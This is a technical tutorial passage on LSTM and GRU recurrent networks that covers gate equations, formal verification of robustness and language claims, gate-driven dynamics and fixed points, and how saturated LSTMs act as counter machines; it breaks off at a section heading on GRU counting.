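# Analysing and verifying LSTM and GRU networks: continuous hidden states, automata extraction and proof methods

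## What a gated recurrent network computes and what it means to verify it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The best-known recurrent networks with gates are the long short-term memory network (LSTM, 1997) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU, 2014). Gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step to scale how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. Verifying such a network means proving mathematically that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that were tried.

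Most large-scale language systems now use transformers, but gated recurrent networks remain in use in 2025 and 2026 where data arrive as a stream and memory is scarce. Examples include speech recognition on small devices, controllers, models of physical processes, and reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) that observe only part of their surroundings at any moment. Some large models also use a close relative of the gate. State-space models such as Mamba multiply each coordinate of their state by a decay factor that depends on the current input. The forget gate of an LSTM does much the same, except that its value also depends on the previous hidden state.

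### One function, applied at every step

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, the paper that introduced the GRU, write a recurrent network in its general form as

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input vector at step t (such as a sensor reading, a slice of audio or a word coded as numbers), hₜ is the hidden state after that step, and F is the step function, which has the same weights at every step. The starting state h₀ is fixed, usually at zero, and a final layer turns hₜ into the desired output, such as a score for each class.

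The simplest choice of F gives the simple recurrent network, also called the Elman network. In the notation used here, close to that of the lecture notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, it reads

hₜ = φ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Training sets the weight matrices W and U and the vector of constants b, which then stay fixed. The weighted sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The activation function φ acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Gates use a third function, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Much of verification theory concerns only this ungated network. For example, the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define recurrent networks this way and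 leave out the LSTM.

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, and the LSTM was designed to fix this. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a weight times the slope of the activation function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, showed that the signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if these factors stay below 1 and grows exponentially if they stay above 1. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so the signal tends to vanish when the weights are smaller than 4 in absolute value. They introduced a memory cell that feeds its value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function. Both the stored value and the error signal then pass from step to step unchanged, and the network could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

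### The LSTM and the GRU

The standard LSTM today has three gates, a candidate value and two state vectors:

- iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ), the input gate
- fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ), the forget gate
- oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ), the output gate
- gₜ = tanh(Wᵍxₜ + Uᵍhₜ₋₁ + bᵍ), the candidate value
- cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, the cell state
- hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ), the hidden state

The superscripts only label which weights belong to which line, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. All six vectors have length n, the number of units. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the gates act on each coordinate separately, so the network can keep one coordinate of the cell state unchanged while it overwrites another.

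Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the input gate to protect the stored value from irrelevant inputs, and the output gate to protect the rest of the network from a stored value that is currently irrelevant. Their cell had no forget gate. Its update was the running sum cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, which can grow until the network breaks down on an endless stream of data with no marked points for a reset. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the forget gate so that the cell could learn to reset itself. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) describes this as replacing the fixed weight of 1 with a gate value. It also says that training starts with a positive constant in the forget gate, which puts the gate's value near 1 so that the cell does not forget before it has learned anything. The last tanh is more a matter of custom. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent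 Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), it gives the output the same range as an ordinary tanh unit.

The GRU does without a separate cell state and manages with two gates:

- rₜ = σ(Wʳxₜ + Uʳhₜ₋₁ + bʳ), the reset gate
- zₜ = σ(Wᶻxₜ + Uᶻhₜ₋₁ + bᶻ), the update gate
- gₜ = tanh(Wᵍxₜ + Uᵍ(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + bᵍ), the candidate value
- hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ gₜ, the hidden state

Cho and colleagues wanted a unit similar to the LSTM's but simpler to compute. Their reset gate lets the network drop old information that has become irrelevant. When the gate is near 0, the candidate depends only on the current input. The update gate controls how much of the old state carries over, and near 1 it keeps nearly everything. Some texts swap zₜ and 1 − zₜ, so interpreting a gate value requires knowing which convention the text uses. In Cho and colleagues' preliminary translation experiments, an ungated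 tanh unit gave no meaningful result.

Each coordinate of a GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so a coordinate that starts in that range never leaves it. The LSTM's cell state has no such fixed limit, and this difference matters a great deal for proofs. Each step can add or subtract almost 1, so after t steps from zero the equations guarantee only that each coordinate lies between −t and t.

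### One step by hand

Take an LSTM with a single unit, so that every vector above is just a number. Let the previous cell value be 2, and let the pre-activations be 3 for the forget gate, 0 for the input gate, 1 for the candidate and 1 for the output gate. Then

- f = σ(3) ≈ 0.953
- i = σ(0) = 0.5
- g = tanh(1) ≈ 0.762
- o = σ(1) ≈ 0.731
- c ≈ 0.953 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.762 ≈ 2.29
- h ≈ 0.731 × tanh(2.29) ≈ 0.72

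The forget gate keeps about 95% of the old value, the input gate lets in half of the candidate, and the rest of the network receives an h of 0.72. In the 1997 design, which had no forget gate, the new cell value would have been 2.38. h reveals little about the cell value here because tanh is nearly flat at values this large. With the same output gate, a cell value of 4 would give an h of about 0.73.

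### A machine with too many states to list

A transition system consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for every state and input. A recurrent network fits this description, and Bollig calls the simple network an "(infinite) automaton" whose states are vectors of real numbers. An LSTM's state has to be the pair (h, c), because the next state depends on both the old h, which enters the gates, and the old c, which enters the sum. For a GRU or a simple network, the state is h alone.

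Verification works best on a much smaller kind of transition system, the deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, one starting state, a set of accepting states, and exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if reading it from the starting state ends in an accepting state, and its language is the set of all strings it accepts.

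A simple automaton can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, Even and Odd, with Even as the start and Odd as the only accepting state. The symbol 1 switches the state and the symbol 0 leaves it unchanged, which gives four transitions in total. On the string 1011, the automaton passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, and accepts. Checking the two transitions on 0 is enough to prove that inserting extra 0s never changes the result for strings of any length.

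An LSTM trained on the same task might answer correctly on every string tested, but its state varies continuously instead of switching between two values. After an odd number of 1s, the cell value might be 0.93 on one string and 0.88 on another, and each new symbol changes it again. Proving that no string, however long, pushes the value across the boundary between "odd" and "even" requires reasoning about a continuous range of values, which a transition table cannot list.

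The table does exist for some networks. A simple network with D units whose activation function outputs only 0 or 1 has at most 2ᴰ states, and Cotterell and colleagues prove that such networks are equivalent to finite automata with probabilities attached. In a narrow sense every network on a real computer is finite too, since the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but this helps little because the number of states can be enormous. The one-unit LSTM above, with h and c in 32 bits each, has up to 2⁶⁴ states, about 18 billion billion.

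### What counts as a proof

The one-unit example shows what a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of networks, has to deal with. Suppose the current input carries an unknown error d between −1 and 1, and the weights turn it into a pre-activation of −d for the input gate and 1 + d for the candidate. The forget and output gates stay as they were. The verifier tries to prove that the new cell value stays below some limit for every such d.

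A simple verifier bounds each quantity separately. The input gate lies between 0.27 and 0.73 and the candidate between 0 and 0.96, so their product lies between 0 and 0.70 and the new cell value between 1.91 and 2.61. The cell value actually never exceeds 2.29. The verifier's upper bound is too high because it combines the largest gate value, which occurs at d = −1, with the largest candidate, which occurs at d = 1, and no single input produces both. The range from 1.91 to 2.61 is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every value the network can reach and some it cannot.

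What the verifier can report depends on the limit:

| Claim about the new cell value | In fact | Result from the separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.7 | true | proved |
| below 2.5 | true | unknown, since the bounds reach 2.61 |
| below 2.2 | false | unknown, until someone tries d = 0 and gets 2.29 |

The input d = 0 in the last row is a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property, and running the network once confirms it. The value 2.61 in the middle row exceeds the limit of 2.5 but exists only in the approximation, so it is usually called a spurious counterexample.

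A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Separate bounds are sound because a range that contains every reachable value cannot miss a violation. A method is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Separate bounds are not complete, as the middle row shows. Splitting the range of d into two cases, −1 to 0 and 0 to 1, takes more work but lowers the upper bounds to 2.46 and 2.39 respectively, which proves the limit of 2.5.

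Testing can fail in the opposite way, by missing a violation. Someone who tries only the two extreme errors gets cell values of 1.91 and 2.16, and might conclude that the limit of 2.2 holds.

The horizon is the number of steps that a claim covers. If the original pre-activations (3, 0, 1 and 1) recur at every step, the cell value runs 2.29, 2.56, 2.82 and so on, so the claim "below 2.5" holds for a horizon of one step but not two. With the gates held at these values, the cell approaches about 8.03 and never passes it. "Below 9" is therefore true at every horizon, but checking steps one at a time cannot prove it. A longer horizon also makes approximation harder, because each step starts from the loosened range produced by the previous step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, name this accumulation of error over time as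 the central difficulty, and their experiments used simple ReLU and tanh networks. Gated networks also contain products of two varying quantities, like the one that caused the difficulty above.

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers scores a wrong answer far below no answer. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, get nothing for "unknown", and lose 150 points for a wrong result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation and sometimes reports that a property holds because it found none. Its developer calls those verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

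The competition is a limited guide for anyone who wants to verify an LSTM. The descriptions of three entrants (α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT) list recurrent networks among the architectures they handle, but the organisers' overview of 25 benchmarks, which leaves out five others, mentions no recurrent networks.

### Three sorts of claim

Researchers can rarely prove that a trained network classifies correctly, because they would need a formal definition of the correct answer. Bollig observes that a formal definition of which pictures show a dog is out of reach, and that anyone who had one would hardly need the network. Researchers therefore prove narrower claims, and for recurrent networks there are three main kinds.

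The most common claim to verify is that a single classification is robust. Given an input sequence that the network assigns to some class, the claim is that shifting the numbers in the sequence, each by at most a small amount ε, cannot change the class. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) require that the original class's score minus each other class's score never be negative. They test their LSTM verifier on images, speech and the sentiment of sentences. The sequence has a known length, so the horizon is fixed. The claim is also local, so a proof for one recording of a spoken word does not establish robustness for any other recording.

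The safety of a controller depends on the loop between the network and the physical system it controls. The network's output acts on the system, and the system's next measurement becomes the network's next input, as when a network drives a car that must keep its distance from the one ahead. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of the verifier CORA call checking this loop closed-loop verification, while open-loop verification concerns only the outputs of the network by itself. In a closed loop, an error at one step changes the network's later inputs, so verification must track the car's state together with the full state of the network. The property to be verified usually involves time as well. Bollig gives the example of a requirement that whenever some variable reaches a critical threshold, it falls back below it in the near future.

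The third sort of claim is that the network agrees with a formal language, and the parity task is a small example. If the network gives each string a score, its language is the set of strings that score at or above a chosen threshold, just as an automaton's language is the set of strings it accepts. Bollig gives the example of a spam filter, whose language is the set of emails it would block. The claim is that the network's language equals that of a known automaton or lies inside it. Such a claim normally covers strings of every length, which no fixed horizon does.

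When no automaton is known in advance, a researcher can build one from the network's behaviour. The method in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) learns an automaton from a set of recorded runs and guarantees that the automaton covers all of them. The method also accepts inputs that do not come from a finite alphabet, such as sensor readings. The guarantee applies only to the recorded runs, so a claim about the network's behaviour on every possible input needs a separate argument.

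## How the gates set the speed and shape of the state's movement

In the one-unit LSTM above, the forget gate kept about 95% of the old cell value at each step, so whatever the cell stores fades gradually, at a rate the gate sets. This gradual fading is why the state of a gated network takes so many intermediate values.

### Memory time

Let the forget gate have the constant value f, and let uₜ stand for the amount that the input gate lets in at step t. For a single unit, the cell update is

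cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Applying the same equation to cₜ₋₁, then to cₜ₋₂ and so on back to the start gives

cₜ = uₜ + f·uₜ₋₁ + f²·uₜ₋₂ + … + fᵗ·c₀

The cell is a leaky accumulator: it adds up its inputs and loses a fixed fraction of the total at each step. An amount that entered k steps ago still contributes fᵏ of its original size. Since fᵏ equals e^(k ln f), this is exponential decay of the form e^(−k/τ), with the memory time

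τ = −1/ln f

After the memory time of τ steps, about 37% (1/e) of a contribution remains. The memory time is about 9.5 steps for f = 0.9 and 99.5 steps for f = 0.99. *Naju* (2026), which describes a state-space model with a similar gate, works out the case f = 0.999. The memory time is then about 999.5 steps, and 13.5% of a contribution remains after 2,000 steps.

The gate is the sigmoid of its pre-activation a, so τ also equals 1/ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ). When a is large, this is close to eᵃ + ½, so raising a by 1 multiplies the memory time by roughly 2.7.

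| Pre-activation | Forget gate | Memory time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 149 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1,097 |

The last two gates look almost alike on a plot, yet one cell remembers about seven times as long as the other.

The formula also holds for a GRU, with the update gate z in place of f. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes both gates as time constants that adapt to the data. A GRU multiplies new information by 1 − z, so a unit that forgets slowly also takes in new information slowly. An LSTM, by contrast, can build up a running total by keeping its forget gate near 1 while its input gate is open.

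### Gates that depend on the data

In a working network, the forget gate's value changes at every step. An old contribution to the state is multiplied by every gate value since it entered, so one value near zero can erase it.

Suppose the gate value f is 0.99 for 99 steps and 0.01 for one step. Its average is 0.98, which would give a memory time of 50 steps, with 13.5% of the stored value left after 100 steps. But the product of the 100 gate values is 0.0037, so only 0.37% is left. The correct memory time comes from averaging the logarithms, since −1 divided by the mean of ln f is 17.9 steps.

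There is also a principled reason to let the data set the speed. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, starts from a simple network in continuous time and speeds up its input by a factor α. To keep up, the state has to move α times as fast, which in discrete steps gives

new state = α · (candidate) + (1 − α) · (old state)

If the speed of the input varies, as it does when people talk faster or slower, α has to vary too. The network must estimate α from the input and its own state, and it does this with a sigmoid of a weighted sum. The result is the update gate of a GRU, with α = 1 − z. According to *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025), Tallec and Ollivier proved that a network needs a mechanism of this sort to tolerate such changes of speed.

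### What one step does to a small disturbance

Since the gates depend on h, and h depends on c, the stored value influences how fast it fades. A small disturbance of the old cell state therefore reaches the new one by more than one route. The derivative of the new cell state with respect to the old one separates them:

dcₜ/dcₜ₋₁ = diag(fₜ) + KₜDₜ₋₁

- Dₜ₋₁ = diag(oₜ₋₁ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ₋₁)))
- Kₜ = diag(cₜ₋₁ ⊙ fₜ′)Uᶠ + diag(gₜ ⊙ iₜ′)Uⁱ + diag(iₜ ⊙ gₜ′)Uᵍ

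diag(v) is the matrix with the vector v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The primes mark derivatives of the activation functions, so f′ = f(1 − f), i′ = i(1 − i) and g′ = 1 − g².

The direct term diag(fₜ) is the leaky accumulator again, and it keeps the units separate. Everything else passes through the hidden state, which mixes them. D measures how strongly a change in c affects h, and K measures how that change in h affects the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. A gate is saturated when its pre-activation is so far above or below zero that its value is practically 1 or 0. Its slope is then practically zero, and so is its part of K. Saturation is also the condition under which a cell can count exactly, as the next section explains.

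In the one-unit LSTM, the indirect route can determine whether a disturbance shrinks or grows. This example uses recurrent weights of 1, a previous output gate of 0.731 and the earlier pre-activations. At a cell value of 2, tanh is nearly flat, so D is only 0.05. The derivative is then 0.953 + 0.025, or about 0.98, and a disturbance shrinks. At a cell value of 0, with the same gates, D is 0.73. The derivative is then 0.953 + 0.293, or about 1.25, so a disturbance grows even though the forget gate is below 1. A memory time computed from the forget gate alone accounts only for the direct route.

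For the full state (h, c), the derivative is a matrix with 2n rows and columns, which Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write out. It contains diag(fₜ) and Kₜ as separate blocks. For the GRU, they obtain

dhₜ/dhₜ₋₁ = diag(z) + diag((1 − z) ⊙ g′)Uᵍ(diag(r) + diag(h ⊙ r′)Uʳ) + diag((h − g) ⊙ z′)Uᶻ

where h is the old state. The three terms are the direct route, the route through the candidate, and the route through the update gate.

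The eigenvalues of such a matrix show how a disturbance changes over many steps. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Pairs of complex eigenvalues describe rotation. Each step multiplies a disturbance along an eigenvector by |λ|, so −1/ln|λ| is the memory time of that direction. If λ is near 1, the disturbance barely changes at each step, and the direction is a slow mode. If |λ| exceeds 1, the disturbance grows.

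This reading is most reliable near a fixed point, a state that the step function maps to itself while the input stays constant. A fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of the matrix there are below 1 in absolute value, and a saddle if some are below and some above. Away from fixed points, the matrix changes at every step, and only the product of the matrices gives the long-run effect.

### Networks with random weights

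Can and colleagues asked which gates create slow modes and which make a network unstable. They studied untrained LSTMs and GRUs, drawing the recurrent weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation a/√n, where n is the number of units and a is set separately for each gate and for the candidate. When a is large, a gate's values lie mostly near 0 or 1. They left out inputs that vary over time and let n grow without limit. In that limit, the eigenvalues depend only on statistics of the network, not on the individual weights.

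The LSTM's forget gate and the GRU's update gate create the slow modes. As these gates become more switch-like, eigenvalues gather near 1. When the gates are fully switch-like and their biases are zero, about half of the GRU's n eigenvalues and about a quarter of the LSTM's 2n eigenvalues equal 1.

The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly control the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The spectral radius grows roughly with the square root of the gate's strength.

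The two architectures differ in what a slow gate does to stability. Without input or constants in the candidate, the all-zero state is a fixed point. In a GRU it is stable if

σ(bʳ)·a < 1

where a is the strength of the candidate's recurrent weights. The update gate cancels out. In an LSTM the condition is

σ(bᶠ) + σ(bᵒ)σ(bⁱ)·a < 1

With all constants at zero, both conditions require a < 2. Setting the LSTM's forget constant to 1, a common starting value, lowers the limit on a to about 1.08. The longer the LSTM's memory, the weaker the feedback through its other gates must be to meet the condition.

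The reset gate also changes how many fixed points a GRU has. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, worked this out more fully for a continuous-time relative of the GRU, again with random weights:

| Strength of the recurrent weights | All-zero state | Effect of a switch-like reset gate |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.41 | stable | no further fixed points |
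| 1.41 to 2 | stable | many unstable fixed points and, above about 1.63, possibly chaos |
| above 2 | unstable | the motion is chaotic even without it |

In chaotic motion, tiny differences between two states grow until their trajectories no longer resemble each other. The 2020 paper placed the start of chaos at the point where the unstable fixed points appear, but in the later analysis chaos requires a stronger reset gate than the fixed points do. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conjecture that the GRU itself has the same abrupt transition to chaos.

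Near this transition, a constant input can make a stable gated network chaotic, whereas input usually suppresses chaos in random networks without gates. A gated network that settles down at zero input may therefore not settle down on real data.

Slow modes are most useful when the directions that would otherwise grow are also slowed. The state is then marginally stable, meaning its leading eigenvalues are at 1 and disturbances in the corresponding directions neither grow nor fade. In the 2021 model, this happens when the update gate is fully switch-like and the recurrent strength is between 2 and about 6.2, provided the reset gate does not vary. A continuum of states can then remain unchanged over time. This set is a continuous attractor if the network also returns to it after a disturbance in any other direction. A line attractor, the one-dimensional case, can store a number as a position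 along the line.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in a simulated network with strong but finite gates. They applied an input for 10 time units, whereas an ungated unit's state would decay in about one time unit. The network summed input along a slow direction and kept the result long after the input stopped, while other inputs faded quickly. With finite gates the state remains slightly unstable, so even the slow memory eventually disappears.

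The theory explains what each gate tends to do, and simulations with 1,000 or 2,000 units match its predicted eigenvalues well. It does not describe any particular trained network, because training makes the weights depend on one another, real inputs change at every step, and a trained classifier may have only 20 units. In a preliminary test, Can and colleagues trained some GRUs and found that those that started with more switch-like update gates learned faster and reached higher accuracy. This suggests that the starting conditions matter, but it does not show which of their properties persist after training.

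### What one or two GRU units can do

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, instead studied GRUs small enough for their dynamics to be drawn. After converting the GRU to continuous time and removing the input, they proved that a single unit has one, two or three fixed points. When there are three, two are stable, so the unit can store one bit.

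Two units are enough to produce 36 different arrangements with more than one fixed point. The arrangement with the most has 11, five of them stable, so the state can settle at any of those five depending on where it starts. Other settings give a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps following, or homoclinic orbits, which leave a fixed point and return to the same one. Jordan and colleagues found no exact line attractor, but they did find a stretch along which the state moves so slowly that it acts as one for a while.

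The update gate does not move these fixed points. The change in one step is (1 − z) ⊙ (g − h), and 1 − z is never zero, so the state stays still only where the candidate g equals h. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the update gate changes only the speed of the motion. This is true if both units have the same gate value, as they do in the catalogue of arrangements. But if one unit moves several times as fast as the other, a stable fixed point can become unstable.

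One of their experiments shows why the arrangement matters for verification. They trained a two-unit GRU to classify sequences of ten numbers by the first three, which were all 1 or all −1; the other seven were random noise. With moderate noise, the trained network had two stable points, one for each class, with a saddle between them. The answer persists on longer sequences unless a large burst of noise carries the state across the boundary. With stronger noise, training produced a limit cycle instead. The test error was still almost zero, but the state kept circling, so the classification depended on when the sequence stopped. Tests at length ten would barely distinguish the two networks, although only the first could satisfy a claim about all lengths.

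### What larger trained networks do

Recent work on larger gated networks has mostly found approximate continuous attractors, if any. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained GRUs and LSTMs with 64 to 256 units to track an angle given its rate of change as input. An ideal solution would be a ring of fixed points, one for every angle. The trained networks mostly had separate stable points with saddles between them, and their eigenvalues showed no clear gap between slow and fast directions. Neither architecture trained successfully when the task was to remember an angle through a delay without input. This failure is weaker evidence about the architectures because it may partly reflect the training setup.

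A broken ring attractor can still be a good memory for a limited time. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, explain why, using theory for continuous-time systems in general. Almost any small change to the weights destroys an exact continuous attractor. In one model of six neurons arranged in a ring, random changes left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. But if the original attractor pulled in nearby states strongly enough, a slow manifold survives nearby. This is a curve or surface that still attracts the state, which then drifts slowly along it. The highest drift speed on the manifold measures how far the system is from a true continuous attractor.

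The useful description therefore depends on how many steps a claim covers. If the state drifts by 0.0001 per step, we can treat the stored value as nearly constant over 50 steps. Over an unlimited number of steps without input, the same state converges to one of a few stable points.

Text classifiers accumulate evidence in a similar way. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Maheswaranathan and colleagues that recurrent sentiment classifiers do this along a line attractor. Each positive or negative word moves the state one way or the other along the line, and its final position determines the predicted sentiment. Later work extended this finding to N classes, with an attractor of N − 1 dimensions.

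The extension does not fit every task. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather. The theory predicts six dimensions, but in networks with 20 units, four dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the GRU's states and five captured 95% in the LSTM's.

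The final states formed seven clear clusters, one per intent, but the search for fixed points at zero input found only five stable points in a GRU with 10 units and three in one with 16. At least some of the clusters are therefore just where the state is when the sentence ends, rather than points where it would settle. This matters when treating each cluster as a state of an automaton.

The task alone is not enough to predict how a network's fixed points are arranged, so each network needs its own examination. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task end up with the same arrangement even when their weights differ widely. But in Jordan and colleagues' memory task, changing the noise was enough to change the arrangement in GRUs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025)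 also describes trained networks that hold memories without any fixed-point attractors.

### Examining one's own network

The examination starts by running the network on real data and saving the full state and every gate's pre-activation at every step. The data should include the longest sequences and the rarest classes that matter. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a GRU on airline queries. It reached 93.7% accuracy overall, but the states for most of the rare intents overlapped, and the network failed completely on one intent with six training examples.

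The next step is to compute a memory time for each unit. For an LSTM, this is the inverse of the average of ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ) over all steps, where a is the forget gate's pre-activation. For a GRU, a is the update gate's pre-activation, with its sign reversed if the software swaps z and 1 − z. Using the pre-activation avoids a rounding problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gate becomes exactly 1 once its pre-activation passes about 17, and the memory time then appears infinite.

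One number per unit is not enough, because a steady leak and an occasional reset can have the same memory time. The gate that dropped once in 100 steps had a memory time of 17.9 steps, and so does a constant gate of about 0.946. A histogram of the gate values tells them apart:

| Behaviour | Gates in an LSTM | Update gate in a GRU |
|---|---|---|
| holds | forget gate near 1, input gate near 0 | near 1 |
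| drifts | forget gate between the extremes, or near 1 with the input gate open | between the extremes |
| switches | forget gate near 1, dropping to near 0 on certain inputs | jumps between values near 1 and near 0 |

Units that hold or switch are the best candidates for a finite-state description, because units that drift pass through a continuous range of values.

The search for fixed points needs a constant input x. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues set it to zero, but a zero vector may correspond to no real word or sensor reading. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), the constant input instead specifies the task condition, and trying several typical inputs is safer still. A numerical optimiser then looks for states s that minimise

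q = ½‖s − F(s, x)‖²

where s is the full state, so (h, c) for an LSTM. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues started the optimiser from more than 25,000 states that had occurred on real sentences and accepted every result with q below 10⁻⁸. Such a result may be only a slow point, where the state moves very little. At q = 10⁻⁸ it still moves by 0.00014 per step, which could add up to 0.14 over 1,000 steps. The threshold should therefore suit the horizon.

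In a GRU, a nearly closed gate can also make this search mistake a slowly changing state for one near a fixed point. If a single unit has z = 0.9999 and its candidate differs from its state by 1, then q is only 5 × 10⁻⁹, although the state is far from a fixed point. Minimising the size of g − h avoids this problem. For an LSTM, dividing the change in each cell value by 1 − f also avoids it.

At each fixed point the search finds, an analyst can compute the eigenvalues of the derivative of the full state update, count those above 1 in absolute value, and convert those just below 1 into memory times. If memory along a direction lasts much longer than the gates of its units alone would produce, the feedback through h is sustaining it. The search can miss fixed points, so its list may be incomplete.

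The last check is to disturb the state along a slow direction and along a fast one, then continue with real inputs well past the length of the longest training sequence. The output of a network with two stable points, like Jordan and colleagues' first GRU, should stay the same after a small disturbance. If the network runs on a limit cycle, its output will start to change as the sequence gets longer.

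## Which finite or counting machines a gated network can imitate

Some LSTMs have a cell that keeps a count with no upper limit. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot replace such a network on strings of every length, even if an analyst has found the network's holding and switching units. Whether a cell can count depends on how close its gates come to 0 and 1.

### What saturated gates do to the cell

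Suppose that every gate is exactly 0 or 1 and every candidate value exactly −1 or 1. The LSTM's update then has only four possible effects on a cell with value c:

| Forget gate | Input gate | New cell value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | c | keep |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reset |
| 1 | 1 | c + 1 or c − 1 | count |
| 0 | 1 | 1 or −1 | overwrite |

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, derives this table by multiplying all of a network's weights by a number N and letting N grow without limit. The result is the saturated network, whose cells hold only whole numbers.

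A saturated LSTM closely resembles a counter machine, which is a finite automaton with a fixed number of counters. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) defines a simplified version. Each input symbol determines whether each counter goes up by 1, goes down by 1, returns to 0 or stays the same. The next state depends on the current state, the symbol and which counters are at zero. Acceptance depends on the final state and which counters end at zero.

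A machine with one counter and three states can recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, written aⁿbⁿ. The counter goes up for each a and down for each b. The machine starts in a state for the a's, moves to a second state at the first b, and moves permanently to a rejecting state if an a comes after a b. It accepts if it ends in the second state with the counter at 0.

No finite automaton can recognise aⁿbⁿ for every n. If an automaton has s states, two of the s + 1 strings containing 0 to s a's must lead to the same state. If those strings are aⁱ and aʲ, the automaton either accepts both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or rejects both, although only aⁱbⁱ is in the language.

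### An LSTM unit that counts

To build the counter as an LSTM unit, set its recurrent weights to zero and choose the other weights so that the pre-activations are

- 20 for the forget, input and output gates, whatever the symbol
- 20 for the candidate when the symbol is a, and −20 when it is b

All three gates are then practically 1, and the cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. On the string aaabbb it runs as follows:

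| Symbol | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden value | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0 |

The final layer accepts if the last hidden value is between −0.5 and 0.5. It rejects aaabb, which ends at 0.762, and aabbb, which ends at −0.762.

This unit alone would also accept abab, so the network needs two more units to check the order. The first adds 1 for each b and nothing for each a, so it becomes nonzero at the first b. The second opens its input gate only if an a arrives when the first is nonzero, and the final layer rejects the string if the second unit is nonzero.

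The count is only as accurate as the saturation. If the forget gate has a value f slightly below 1 and everything else stays the same, the cell value after aⁿbⁿ is

−(1 − fⁿ)² / (1 − f)

instead of 0. For small n this is about −(1 − f)n², so the error grows with the square of the count. A forget gate with a pre-activation of 7 has a memory time of 1,097 steps, which sounds ample. Yet with that gate the unit accepts aⁿbⁿ only up to n = 24.

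### Why a GRU unit cannot do the same

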